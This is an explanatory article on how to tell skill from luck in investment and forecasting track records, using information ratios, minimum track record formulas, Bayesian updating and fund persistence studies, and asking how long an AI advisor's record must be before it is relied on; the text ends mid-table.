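# Telling skill from luck in investment and forecasting records, and how long an AI advisor's record must be

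## What a track record measures and why luck hides skill

A track record is a dated series of decisions or forecasts by a person, fund or computer system, with the outcome of each. People rely on track records when they cannot judge the reasoning behind advice, as when a pension trustee chooses a fund manager or someone decides how far to trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system that gives financial or strategic advice. A good record can come from skill, which should keep producing good results, or from luck, which will not. When outcomes are noisy, the two look alike for a long time.

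An investor is deciding whether to trust a fund that has beaten its benchmark by two percentage points a year for five years. The benchmark is the passive alternative, usually an index such as the S&P 500 that anyone can buy cheaply. If the margin lasts, $100,000 growing at 10% a year becomes about $673,000 in twenty years, against $466,000 at 8%. If the margin was luck, the investor will pay an active manager's fees for nothing.

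The usual approach splits any result into skill and luck. Skill is the part of performance expected to recur if the fund faced the same kind of decisions again, and luck is everything else. In *Trying and Failing to Untangle Skill and Luck* (RealClearMarkets, 2011), the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin described a continuum with running races, where the fastest runner wins, at one end and roulette at the other. According to a CFA Institute account of a talk by Mauboussin, a game involves some skill if a player could lose on purpose. This test is awkward to apply to stock-picking because, where prices are fair, picking losers is as hard as picking winners, trading costs aside.

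### Measuring the margin

A fund that beats the index by two percentage points a year does not necessarily owe both points to skill. Suppose the index returned 8% a year, cash 3% and the fund 10%. If the fund's stocks rise and fall 1.2 times as far as the market, an investor could have earned 9% without picking stocks, by borrowing a little to buy more of the index (3% plus 1.2 times the index's five-point lead over cash). Only the remaining point is alpha, the average return beyond what exposure to the market and to known styles of stock, such as small or cheap companies, would have earned. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose from here on that the fund has the same market risk as the index and no style tilt, so that both points count as alpha.

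The margin also varies from year to year. A fund that averages two points ahead may finish nine ahead one year and four behind the next. Tracking error measures this variation as the yearly standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of the fund's return relative to its benchmark. In this example, it is five points. The information ratio (IR) divides alpha by the standard deviation of the return left after removing the benchmark's effect, which in this simple case is also five points, so the fund's IR is 0.4. The Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe introduced in 1966, compares the fund with a risk-free asset instead of an index. The fund earned seven points more than cash, so if its whole return has a standard deviation of 16 points, its Sharpe ratio is 0.44.

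An IR of 0.4 is respectable. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, cites a scale by Richard Grinold and Ronald Kahn that rates 0.5 as good and 1.0 as exceptional. Thomas Goodwin, whose ten-year comparison Kidd also cites, found very few managers who could sustain even 0.5, and Kidd puts the professional consensus for a superior ratio at 0.2 or 0.3. But the ratio doesn't show whether the margin came from the manager's strategy or an unexpected event, or whether it built up through many small gains or one large one. A manager can also improve it by picking a more favorable starting date or an index that is easier to beat. Kidd makes all these points but then writes that the IR "can be used as an absolute measure of manager skill", which is hard to reconcile with these limitations.

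Whether the two-point margin is evidence of anything depends on the standard error, the typical distance between an average over a few years and the true long-run average. The standard error equals the yearly noise divided by the square root of the number of years. Here, that is five points divided by the square root of five, or about 2.2 points, which is more than the margin. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the t-statistic, here 0.9, and the usual bar for calling a result different from zero is about 2. Gundersen (2022) shows in *The Sharpe Ratio* that the t-statistic is also the ratio of the average to the standard deviation, multiplied by the square root of the number of observations. A record therefore has to be four times as long to double its t-statistic. If returns follow a bell curve, a fund with no skill will do at least as well as this one in 19% of five-year periods.

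Separating skill from luck also lets us forecast a fund's alpha. Suppose that true alphas across all funds average zero, with a standard deviation of one point. Luck in a five-year average has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Variances (squared standard deviations) add, one for skill and about five for luck, so skill accounts for about a sixth of the variance among five-year records. The best guess at this fund's true alpha is then a sixth of the two points it recorded, or about 0.3 points a year. This is the reversion to the mean that Mauboussin describes, and it is stronger in activities that involve more luck. The one-point standard deviation is an assumption, and researchers disagree about the real figure.

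### Coin-flippers and winning runs

So far we have considered one fund in isolation. In practice, investors hear of a fund because it did well, and that changes how much evidence of skill its record provides.

Suppose 1,024 people each guess at random on ten coin flips. On average, 512 get the first flip right, 256 get the first two, and one gets all ten. The chance that at least one person gets all ten is 63%. If an investor had picked one person before the first flip, ten correct guesses from that person would have been surprising, because the chance was 1 in 1,024. Finding someone with a perfect record afterwards is not evidence of skill, because in a group this large, guessing alone produces such a record more often than not.

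Warren Buffett gave the best-known version of the coin-flipping argument in a 1984 talk, *The Superinvestors of Graham-and-Doddsville*. If 225 million Americans each bet a dollar on a coin flip and kept staking their winnings, about 220,000 would win ten flips in a row and 215 would win twenty, each turning a dollar into more than a million. Some of the winners would write books on their technique, but 225 million orangutans would produce about as many winners.

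Buffett, though, used the example to argue that luck does not explain every winning record. If 40 of the 215 winning orangutans came from one zoo in Omaha, people would ask the keeper what they ate. Buffett claimed to know a similar cluster of investors, who had learned from Benjamin Graham to buy companies for less than they were worth. His argument depends on two conditions. He had identified these investors as superior many years earlier, rather than by searching thousands of records for them. Their portfolios also hardly overlapped, which matters because a hundred followers copying one caller's flips count as one case.

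One of them, Walter Schloss, has a record that luck explains poorly. Based on the yearly figures in Buffett's talk, Schloss's partnership beat the S&P index by an average of 13 points a year from 1956 to 1983, before the general partner's share, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The ratio is about 1 and the t-statistic about 5, so thousands of investors without skill would seldom produce even one such record. But the 13 points are a margin over the index, not an alpha, and an analyst today would attribute part of that margin to the general style of buying cheap, obscure companies.

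A long unbroken run is more famous but less informative. Bill Miller, a fund manager at Legg Mason, beat the market for 15 years. According to Fortune's *Luck vs skill what Bill Gross and Bill Miller have in common* (2014), he then underperformed badly from 2006 and stepped down from the main fund in 2012. His run was no help to investors who bought the fund at the end of it. The chance of calling 15 coin flips in a row correctly is 1 in 32,768, but if 3,000 funds each flipped a coin once a year for forty years, about one run of that length would turn up. Real funds face worse odds than a coin. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues) reports that 79% of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, and 65% did in 2024. Miller's run is therefore better evidence of skill than the coin arithmetic suggests.

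Unlike coin flips, fund results do not appear to be independent of one another. On the same scorecard, only 7% of the large-company funds in the top half of their group in 2021 stayed there in both of the next two years, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Of those in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there in both of the next two years. Results from independent coins would not vary that much. The likely reason is that funds holding similar stocks win and lose together, as in Buffett's problem of copied calls, so several hundred fund records contain much less evidence than several hundred coins would.

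### Two ways to be wrong

*False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (Harvey and Liu, 2020) describes two mistakes an investor can make when using a test to choose managers. One is to trust a manager who was merely lucky, called a Type I error or false positive. The other is to reject a manager who has skill, called a Type II error or miss. The power of a test is the chance that it detects skill of a given size when the manager has it.

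A test can miss most skilled funds and still pass many lucky ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, of 1,000 funds, 100 have a true alpha of two percentage points a year and 900 have none, and all have a tracking error of five points. After five years, an investor keeps every fund whose t-statistic exceeds 2. About 13 of the 100 skilled funds pass, so the test's power is 13% and the investor misses the other 87. About 20 unskilled funds also pass, so about three in five of the funds the investor keeps passed by luck.

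Lowering the bar to a t-statistic of 1 lets in 46 of the skilled funds and 143 of the others. This trade-off is unavoidable for a record of fixed length. López de Prado (2018) says in *Type I and Type II Errors in Finance (Presentation Slides)* that a low rate of false positives comes only with a high rate of misses. Where to set the bar depends on how bad each mistake is. Harvey and Liu describe an investor who considers a false positive five times as bad as a miss, and they object that the usual methods cannot take such a preference into account.

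In this example, a fund that passes the bar of 2 is only about 40% likely to be skilled. A fund without skill has only about a 2% chance of passing, but unskilled funds are so numerous that they make up most of those that pass. Reading the 2% as a 98% chance of skill is a common mistake. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, list it among five errors that undermine most analyses of the ratio, along with neglecting power and the sample size a test needs. It is just as easy to read too much into a failed test. Failing a test with 13% power is very weak evidence that a fund lacks skill, and Harvey and Liu conclude that existing studies of mutual funds lack the power to detect the managers who outperform. Statistical corrections for testing many candidates at once raise the bar, so more skilled funds fail.

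### Forecasts, and why the distant ones are hardest

Some advisors give probabilities instead of running portfolios. The usual measure for them is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a natural benchmark. Some writers, including Mauboussin and Callahan (2022) in *Feedback*, add the squared error for the event not happening, which doubles every score.

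Luck also affects these scores. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a forecaster whose probabilities are ten points off with an imaginary one who knows the true odds. On questions that are even bets, the error worsens the score by 0.01 per question on average, while chance moves each score by about 0.1. Over 100 questions, the noise in the average shrinks to 0.01, and the worse forecaster comes out ahead 16% of the time. Over 400 questions, that falls to 2%. MacKay won a departmental contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, when a convincing win would have needed a margin of about 0.02. MacKay accepts that the win was probably lucky.

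Weather forecasters quickly answer more than 400 questions. Mauboussin and Callahan describe an experiment by Allan Murphy and Harald Daan in which forecasters made more than 20,000 predictions of wind speed, visibility, and rain or snow in each of two years. The forecasters began overconfident, received detailed feedback after the first year, and were much more accurate in the second year.

If MacKay's two forecasters answer twenty questions about the world five years ahead, the noise in the average is 0.022, more than twice the expected penalty for the error, and the worse forecaster wins about one time in three. Even that estimate is optimistic because it assumes the twenty outcomes are independent. Mauboussin and Callahan's *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* uses "breadth" for the number of independent opportunities an investor has, and breadth can be far smaller than the number of positions.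 If one recession would settle many of the twenty questions together, so that each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.3, the twenty outcomes provide about as much information as three independent ones.

The answers also come late. After five years, the manager may have left, or the developer may have replaced the AI model that gave the advice. In *Feedback*, Mauboussin and Callahan propose breaking an investment case into short forecasts that can be scored, such as an 80% chance that a company adds more than 110 subscribers by the end of the quarter. These forecasts give answers within months, but a person could be good at predicting quarterly subscriber growth and poor at judging what the company will be worth in ten years.

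There are four views on how much a record can establish under these conditions. The first is that fund returns are so noisy that skill takes decades to show. The second is that skilled managers exist, but competition hides them from investors because money flows to the winners until their advantage is gone. The third, more hopeful view comes from people who run forecasting contests, where participants answer many separate questions. These organizers find that a few hundred questions are enough to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. The fourth and most sceptical view is that no record is enough by itself, because people can manufacture records, by selection or by design. This disagreement matters in practice for an AI advisor, because someone has to decide how long its record must be, and of what kind, before relying on it. The advisor can answer thousands of short questions in a day, but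 the advice people most want from it may prove right or wrong only years later.

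## The view that returns take decades to show skill

The investor whose fund has a t-statistic of 0.9 after five years could wait for a longer record. The length of the wait depends on the fund's information ratio, and it is usually decades at the ratios good managers achieve.

### How many years it takes

Since the standard error is the tracking error divided by the square root of the number of years, T, the t-statistic depends only on T and the IR:

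t = IR × √T, or equivalently T = (t / IR)²

The fund in the example has an IR of 0.4, so it needs (2 / 0.4)² = 25 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Because the formula squares the ratio, a fund with half the IR needs four times as long. The table gives the years for other funds, assuming each keeps earning the alpha shown.

| Alpha (points a year) | Tracking error 4 | Tracking error 5 | Tracking error 6 | Tracking error 8 |
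|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 years | 100 years | 144 years | 256 years |
| 2 | 16 years | 25 years | 36 years | 64 years |
| 3 | 7 years | 11 years | 16 years | 28 years |
| 4 | 4 years | 6 years | 9 years | 16 years |

A fund that beats its benchmark by two points a year with a tracking error of six points needs 36 years to show skill. In the table, only funds with an information ratio of at least 0.67 can do so in less than ten years, and Grinold and Kahn already rate 0.5 as good. Kidd reports a professional consensus that a ratio of 0.2 or 0.3 is superior, but a fund needs 44 years at 0.3 and 100 years at 0.2. Exceptional records take less time. Walter Schloss, with a ratio of about 1, would have needed four years.

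The table also understates the wait, because it ignores power. If a fund's true alpha is two points and its tracking error is six, its t-statistic after 36 years will be 2 on average. Luck will push it above 2 in half of all cases and below in the other half, so a fund with real skill still fails the test half the time. To give the fund an 80% chance of passing, the expected t-statistic has to be 0.84 above the bar. With the exact bar of 1.96 for 95% confidence, that makes 2.80, and squaring it gives

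T = 7.85 / IR²

This comes to 31 years at an IR of 0.5, 49 years at 0.4 and 196 years at 0.2.

A firm that chooses among many trading strategies may want more certainty than that. In *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019) of Capital Fund Management, a Paris investment firm, calculate that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data to show with 99.9% confidence that its returns are not noise. They write that managed futures strategies commonly have Sharpe ratios of only 0.3 to 0.5 after a firm removes the part of their returns shared with strategies it already runs. For many kinds of asset, the usable price history covers a couple of decades at most, so a firm cannot decide whether to adopt such a strategy from returns alone.

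### Why daily returns do not shorten the wait

A fund publishes a price every trading day, so five years supply about 1,260 daily returns instead of five yearly ones. The extra data hardly change the t-statistic, because the margin is smaller relative to the noise over shorter periods. For the fund with a two-point margin and a tracking error of five points, the average monthly margin is 0.17 points and the monthly noise is 1.44 points, which gives a t-statistic of 0.9 over 60 months. The average daily margin is 0.008 points and the daily noise is 0.31 points, which again gives a t-statistic of 0.9 over 1,260 days.

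Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, proved the general result that the only way to estimate an average growth rate more accurately is to observe more calendar time. The logarithmic return over five years is the sum of the daily logarithmic returns. That sum equals the logarithm of the final value minus the logarithm of the starting value, because everything in between cancels out. The estimate therefore depends on the same two values whether the investor checks the price every day or only at the beginning and end.

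An investor can learn within months how volatile a fund is, though learning whether its returns show skill may take decades. Each movement between the start and end of the record is evidence of how large the fund's movements tend to be, so sampling more often does improve the estimate of variance. Merton calculates that the error in a variance estimated from annual data is about nineteen times the error from daily data covering the same period.

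The same difficulty affects the average return on the whole stock market. From 1926 to 1978, American shares returned an average of 8.15% a year more than Treasury bills in Merton's data. With a yearly standard deviation of about 20 points, the standard error after 52 years is still 2.8 points. When Merton gave less weight to the more volatile months, which is the better method if the true average is constant, the estimate rose to 10.36%. These two reasonable estimates differ by more than the alpha that our investor hopes to detect in one fund. Subtracting the benchmark helps the investor by removing most of the market's noise. Cutting the noise from 20 points to five divides the wait for a given margin of error by sixteen.

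More frequent decisions can also shorten the record needed to show skill, because they raise the IR, provided that each decision has some edge and is partly independent of the others. A manager who makes 500 separate bets a year gives an investor more evidence of skill or luck than one who makes five. Recording the value of the same five bets every day adds almost no evidence.

### Lopsided returns and the minimum track record

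The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that noise follows a bell curve. Many strategies instead earn small, steady gains and occasionally suffer a large loss, as an insurer does. The record of such a strategy looks better than the strategy is until a large loss occurs.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, allow for this with a minimum track record length. It is the number of observations at which a measured Sharpe ratio exceeds a chosen threshold with a chosen level of confidence. López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, gives the formula:

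n = 1 + [1 − γ₃ × SR + ((γ₄ − 1) / 4) × SR²] × [z / (SR − SR*)]²

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per observation (per month, for monthly data), and SR* is the threshold, often zero. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. Skewness, γ₃, is negative when the extreme returns are mostly losses. Kurtosis, γ₄, rises with the frequency of extreme returns in either direction and equals 3 for a bell curve. The last bracket is the years-needed formula in another form, and the first bracket corrects it for skewness and kurtosis.

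A fund with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5, or 0.144 a month, needs a record of 132 months (11.0 years) for a threshold of zero if its returns follow a bell curve. In that case, the first bracket is 1.01 and the last one, squared, is about 130. If the fund's skewness is −0.72 and its kurtosis 5.78, the first bracket rises to 1.13 and the fund needs 12.3 years. The years-needed formula gives 16 years at the same ratio because it uses a bar of 2 instead of 1.645. Switching from monthly to daily data reduces the 11.0 years to 10.8, in line with Merton's result. The small gain comes from measuring the standard deviation more precisely.

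The correction matters more for records that look excellent. López de Prado describes a fund with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years. If its returns followed a bell curve, the formula would require only 15 months of data, and after two years the investor could be 98% confident that the true ratio was above zero. But the fund's skewness is −2.4 and its kurtosis is 10.2, which raises the minimum to 35 months and reduces the confidence to 91%.

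Hedge fund indexes differ in the same way. In López de Prado's data, an index of macro funds, which bet on currencies, interest rates and whole markets, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.32 and needs 1.6 years of returns to show that its true ratio is above zero. An index of relative value funds, which bet on price gaps between related securities, has a higher ratio, 1.63, but needs 3.7 years because its returns are more lopsided. Zero is a low threshold, since an investor who holds the whole stock market also expects a ratio above it. A test for skill should apply the formula to returns relative to the benchmark.

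Even then, the result is a minimum. The calculation uses the Sharpe ratio the fund happened to achieve, so it makes no allowance for statistical power. It also ignores how many other strategies someone tried first, as Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin point out in *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026). Their trading platform uses the minimum length as one of five tests, and another, the deflated Sharpe ratio, corrects for the number of attempts.

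### How fast a record should change a belief

Most investors want to know how confident to be that a manager has skill, and how much another year of returns should change that confidence. They don't need a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". Under Bayes' rule, the updated odds of skill equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the record is if the manager has skill than if not.

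Suppose a skilled manager has a known alpha and an unskilled one has an alpha of zero, with the same tracking error. For bell-curve noise, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio after T years is

T × (alpha × average margin − alpha² / 2) / (tracking error)²

If the manager's average margin equals the skilled manager's alpha, this simplifies to IR² × T / 2. An investor who starts out 5% confident that the manager is skilled puts the odds at 1 to 19. Being 95% confident means odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 361, which has a natural logarithm of 5.89. At an IR of 0.5, each year adds 0.125 to the log odds, so the investor needs 47 years.

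Five good years hardly change the investor's belief that the manager is skilled. They multiply the odds by 1.87, which raises a 5% belief to 9%. Even if the manager does twice as well over those five years as a skilled manager should, the belief rises only to 26%. Going from 5% to 50% takes 24 of the 47 years, so an investor who could reach 50% another way, such as by examining how the manager makes decisions, would wait 24 fewer years.

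These calculations are illustrative, not published findings, and assume constant skill, bell-curve noise and the right benchmark. Constant skill is the least plausible of the three over 47 years. Bernardini and de Castro (2021), in *Is it a great Autonomous Trading Strategy*, note that financial markets change abruptly, after which older data no longer describe the same process. They add that some trading programs will never pass a given performance threshold. If a manager with an IR of 0.5 keeps an edge for ten years and then loses it, the expected t-statistic is only 1.6 when the edge disappears, and further years would lower it.

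An error in the benchmark is harder to notice. If the benchmark omits a style of stock that earns an extra percentage point a year, a manager who holds that style gets credit for the point every year. A longer record reduces the noise but not this error, so the investor becomes increasingly confident in skill the manager doesn't have.

*I Let an AI Test My Life's Work* (Spitznagel, 2026) describes the author's fifteen years as an equity-strategy partner in the 1990s and early 2000s, when he earned about one percentage point a year over the S&P 500. If the tracking error was four points, the t-statistic for the whole period is about 1. That record should raise the probability that a manager is skilled from 50% to 62%.

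Spitznagel, who is retired and has no clients to lose, gave an AI the strategy behind a personal portfolio and told it to criticize the strategy harshly. The test found no edge over chance, and Spitznagel now writes of "a quiet distrust of my own track record". This is weaker evidence against the strategy than it seems, because with fifteen years of data and a tracking error of four percentage points, a real edge of one point a year would pass the usual significance test only about one time in six. An AI can make such a test easier to run, but it can't supply the extra years of data needed to detect an edge that small.

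### Whether to invest before skill is proven

Investors have to put their money somewhere while they wait for evidence of skill, and choosing an index fund for 36 years is also a decision. Baks, Metrick and Wachter argue in *Should Investors Avoid All Actively Managed Mutual Funds?* (2001) that people often move too quickly from "the data do not rule out luck" to "I will not invest". Rejecting luck and justifying an investment require different evidence.

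One study covered 1,437 American share funds operating at the end of 1996, counting only the returns earned under each fund's current manager. The average record was 51 months long. By the years-needed formula, a manager would need an information ratio (IR) of 0.97 to reach a t-statistic of 2 in that time. Robert Sanborn of the Oakmark Fund had the strongest record statistically, with an estimated alpha of 0.92 percentage points a month over 64 months and a t-statistic of 3.8. But even if none of the 1,437 managers had any skill, there would be an 18% chance that the best of them would do that well, so a conventional test cannot rule out that Sanborn was lucky.

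Baks and colleagues then asked how sceptical an investor would have to be to avoid every one of these funds. In their model, an unskilled manager trails the benchmark because of fees and trading costs, while a skilled one may beat it. The investor starts with a belief about how common skill is, updates it on each manager's record, and buys a fund if its expected alpha after costs is positive. An investor who initially believed that two managers in 10,000 have skill, and that one in 10,000 has an alpha above 0.25 points a month before fees, would still buy at least one fund. At that rate, a group of 1,437 managers would probably contain no skilled manager. *Bayesian Performance Evaluation* (Baks, Metrick and Wachter, 1999), an earlier version of the work, put the share of managers with an alpha above 0.25 points a month at one in 100,000.

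One of their examples is the Guardian Park Avenue fund, which Charles Albers ran from 1972 to the end of 1996. Its estimated alpha was 0.24 percentage points a month with a standard error of 0.086, a t-statistic of 2.8 after more than 24 years. Suppose an investor initially believes that one manager in 100 has skill and one in 1,000 has an alpha above 0.25 points a month. After seeing this record, the investor should expect an alpha of about 0.13 points a month, or 1.6 points a year, after fees.

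Justifying an investment in a fund takes less evidence than establishing that the fund is skilled. Suppose a skilled fund beats its benchmark by two points a year after costs and an unskilled one trails by one point, both with a tracking error of five points. An investor can then expect to match the benchmark if the chance of skill is one in three, because a one-third chance of gaining two points balances a two-thirds chance of losing one. If the investor initially puts the chance of skill at 10% and the fund beats its benchmark by two points a year, that chance reaches one in three after about eight years, but takes 29 years to reach 95%. Starting from 1%, it takes 22 years to reach one in three. The same distinction applies to using an AI advisor before its record is conclusive.

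The argument supports buying only a few active funds. With the beliefs used in the Guardian example, few of the 1,437 funds were worth buying, and the tenth-best had an expected alpha of only 0.02 points a month. Baks and colleagues left out taxes and sales charges. Guardian's sales charge was as high as 4.5% in 1996, enough to cancel almost three years of its expected alpha. Baks and colleagues also assumed that skill stays constant, though they acknowledged that competition, a manager's age or a growing portfolio could erode it. Fat-tailed returns were less of a problem, and made very little difference to the results in a simulation of ten years of returns for 1,000 unskilled funds.

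Their method also deals with the coin-flipping problem. An investor who picks the best of 1,437 records would normally have to discount it because it was chosen from so many. In their model, the sceptical starting belief already includes that discount, so the investor can judge each manager's record separately. This works only if the starting belief is about right. If skill is rarer than the investor thinks, the funds that look worth buying will mostly be lucky ones, and the investor can learn almost nothing about how common skill is from a single fund's returns.

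## Why winning funds rarely keep winning: no skill, or skill competed away

An investor who cannot wait 36 years to judge one fund can look at many funds at once. If some managers are skilled, this year's winners should win again next year more often than other funds do, because skill, unlike luck, should carry over from year to year. Economists call this persistence. A test for persistence pools hundreds of records, so it can detect skill in the group even when no single record is long enough to show which managers have it.

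Even if some funds have skill, one year's winners are only slightly more likely than chance to win again the next. Suppose again that true alphas vary across funds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and that yearly noise has a standard deviation of five. A fund in the top half of its group one year then has about a 51% chance of being in the top half the next year, against 50% if no fund has skill. From one five-year period to the next, the chance is about 55%. In a group of 300 winners, luck alone moves the share that repeat by about three points, and by more if the funds hold similar stocks. One pair of years is therefore almost no evidence either way, and a convincing test needs decades of data.

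### Last year's winners

The best-known test, *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997), covers 1,892 American share funds between 1962 and 1993. At the start of each year, Carhart sorted the funds into ten groups by their return over the previous year, then tracked an equal investment in every fund of each group for a year.

In the year after sorting, the top tenth of funds returned about eight percentage points more than the bottom tenth. Adjusting only for market risk, Carhart estimated an alpha of 2.6 percentage points a year for the top group and −5.4 for the bottom.

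Most of this gap disappeared when Carhart also adjusted for three styles: small companies, cheap companies and momentum. Momentum is the tendency of the past year's best-performing stocks to keep doing well for another year. The styles accounted for 4.6 of the eight points, differences in fees for 0.7 and trading costs for 1.0. Nearly all of the remaining 1.7 points came from the worst funds. The top group beat the second-worst group by 5.4 points, and styles and costs explained all but 0.1 points of that difference.

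Few of the winners seem to have followed momentum deliberately. With so many funds, some will happen to hold many of last year's best stocks, and if they keep them they will do well for another year. When Carhart grouped funds by how closely their returns followed momentum, the momentum funds did not earn substantially more than the others, probably because fees and trading costs used up the gains. More than 80% of the funds in the top-performing group dropped out of it each year. After one year, the differences between performance groups were no longer statistically significant, except for the worst funds.

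Losing funds keep losing partly because they charge high fees. The worst tenth charged an average of 1.92% a year, while the other groups charged between 1.1% and 1.2%. These fees recur every year, so they keep a fund near the bottom even if its manager picks stocks as well as anyone else. But the worst funds trailed by about twice their fees and estimated trading costs, and Carhart could not explain the rest.

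A one-year return is a noisy measure of skill, so Carhart also sorted funds by their alpha over three years. The results were more favorable to managers. Funds in the top tenth had a 17% chance of staying there in the next period, against 10% by chance, and the top group later beat the bottom group by about five percentage points a year. Differences in style explained none of that gap, and differences in costs explained about two points of it. But the top group's alpha after costs was only 0.02 percentage points a month, so its managers earned back their costs and almost nothing more. Carhart was also wary of using the same model to pick the winners and to judge them afterwards, because a style missing from the model would inflate the same funds' alphas in both periods.

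Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, repeated the one-year test on the years from 1994 to 2018 and found no significant persistence. Buying the previous year's winners every January would have given an investor no reliable advantage over that period. This result is easier to reconcile with Carhart's momentum explanation than with lasting skill, since returns to momentum vary a great deal from one period to another.

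### Funds that disappear

About a third of the funds in Carhart's data had closed by the end of 1993. Most commercial databases omitted closed funds, and studying only the survivors makes the average fund look better than it was, an error called survivorship bias. An investor choosing a fund in 1975 could not have known which ones would close. The closed funds were much smaller than the survivors and had charged 1.44% a year, compared with 1.07%.

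Survivorship bias can also create persistence where there is no skill. Suppose that 200 bold funds beat or trail the benchmark by ten points each year at random, and 200 cautious funds beat or trail it by one point. Half of each year's winners will win again. Now suppose that any fund trailing by ten points closes and is dropped from the database. After two years, the only bold funds left are the 50 that won twice. All 200 cautious funds remain, of which 50 won twice, 50 lost twice and 100 won once. Of the 150 first-year winners now in the database, 100, or 67%, won in the second year, compared with half of the remaining first-year losers.

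Closures have the opposite effect if funds close only after two bad years in a row. Every first-year loser still in the database must then have won in the second year, so the data contain too many recoveries. Carhart raised a related problem with an earlier study by Mark Grinblatt and Sheridan Titman, which found somewhat stronger persistence over five-year periods but included only funds that survived the following five years.

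### The S&P scorecards

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, publishes yearly persistence scorecards that include closed funds. It earns money by licensing its indices, including to index funds that compete with the funds it ranks, so it benefits commercially if investors conclude that picking active managers is futile. But it prints its tables in full, so readers can check its summaries.

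Nelesen, Hyman and Di Gioia report in *Canada Persistence Scorecard* that of 169 Canadian funds in the top quarter of their categories in 2021, one stayed in the top quarter in each of the next four years. A fund without skill has a one-in-four chance of a top-quarter finish each year, and so a 1 in 256 chance of four in a row. Among 169 funds, chance alone would produce an average of 0.66 such runs, compared with the one observed.

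The test would also miss a good deal of skill. If each of those funds had a 35% chance of staying in the top quarter every year instead of 25%, only 2.5 would be expected to survive, and there would still be a 28% chance of finding one or none. Ganti and colleagues describe the five-year results in the United States as "bleak", but three of the 469 top-quarter funds in the four company-size categories stayed there for the full period, compared with 1.8 expected by chance.

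A fund has a 1 in 16 chance of staying in the top half for four more years, so this test leaves more survivors to count. The table adds up the year-end 2025 results by region.

| Share funds | In the top half in 2021 | Stayed there through 2025 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, large companies | 334 | 15 (4.5%) | 21 |
| US, all | 1,010 | 80 (7.9%) | 63 |
| Canada, seven categories | 336 | 42 (12.5%) | 21 |
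| Europe, six categories | 1,929 | 302 (15.7%) | 121 |

Ganti and colleagues emphasize the large-company funds as evidence that outperformance tends to come from luck, but that is the only row where fewer funds stayed in the top half than chance would predict. In the other rows, more funds stayed than chance would predict. The comparison also slightly understates persistence, because it counts funds that close or merge as having dropped out.

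Over shorter periods, American large-company funds stayed near the top more often than chance would predict. Of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there through 2025, against 25% expected by chance. Of those in the top quarter, 29% kept their place for both years, against 6% by chance. In the previous year's scorecard, the top-quarter figure was zero. Managers' skill cannot have changed that much in a year, so most of the swing must come from something the funds have in common.

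Edwards, Di Gioia and Smith, in *Europe Persistence Scorecard*, suggest that momentum explains why winning European funds kept winning, and cite Carhart. Their indices of stocks with strong recent returns beat the wider market by a large margin over the five years to 2025, in Europe, America and worldwide. When the same stocks keep winning, the funds that hold them do too. The European result therefore looks like a return of the pattern Carhart found, and it is weak evidence of skill even though far more funds stayed at the top than would be expected by chance.

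The scorecards also compare consecutive five-year periods. Of the American large-company funds in the top half over the five years to 2020, 40% were in the top half again over the five years to 2025. That is below the 50% that S&P gives as the result of chance, because a quarter of the funds had closed, merged or changed style in the meantime. Of the rest, 53% repeated, but leaving out the closed funds brings back some survivorship bias, so the 53% is not good evidence of skill. Among funds investing in small companies, only 15% repeated and 58% fell to the bottom half, probably because a style popular with the earlier winners went out of favor.

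The European summary appears to contain a mistake. Edwards and colleagues write that 16% of the 408 top-half funds investing in global shares stayed in the top half over the next five years. Their more detailed table, which divides the same funds into quarters, implies that about 44% did and that 16% closed or merged. The columns seem to have been swapped, and the same thing happened in the other share categories.

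In both the American and the Canadian tables, however, bad funds are more likely to disappear. Over five years, 23% of American share funds in the bottom quarter closed or merged, compared with 10% in the top quarter. In Canada, the figures were 25% for the bottom half and 10% for the top half.

### Money that follows the winners

Investors move money in response to fund records, and this changes what a fund can earn. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, argue that returns should therefore not persist even if most managers are skilled.

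In their model, each manager has some edge, measured as the return above the benchmark on the first dollar invested, before costs. The edge shrinks as the fund grows. A manager with $10 million can buy a neglected stock without moving its price, but a manager with $10 billion will push the price up while buying, or will have to spread the money over weaker ideas. Nobody knows a manager's edge at the start, so investors estimate it from returns. They add money to any fund they expect to beat the benchmark after costs and fees, and withdraw it from any fund they expect to trail. The money stops moving when

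edge on the first dollar − costs per dollar − fee = 0

Berk and Green use a fee of 1.5% and an average edge of 6.5 points for new managers. Suppose, for illustration, that costs rise by one point for every $100 million in the fund. Manager A, with an expected edge of 6.5 points, will attract $500 million, because at that size costs take five points and the fee takes the other 1.5. Manager B, with an expected edge of 3.5 points, will attract $200 million.

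Suppose A then beats the benchmark by ten points in the first year. In Berk and Green's figures, managers' edges have a standard deviation of six points and the yearly noise is 20 points, so investors should attribute only about 8% of the surprise to skill. They raise their estimate of A's edge by 0.8 points, and the fund grows to $583 million.

| | Expected edge on first dollar | Fund size | Costs per dollar | Fee | Expected margin for investors | Manager's yearly fees |
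|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
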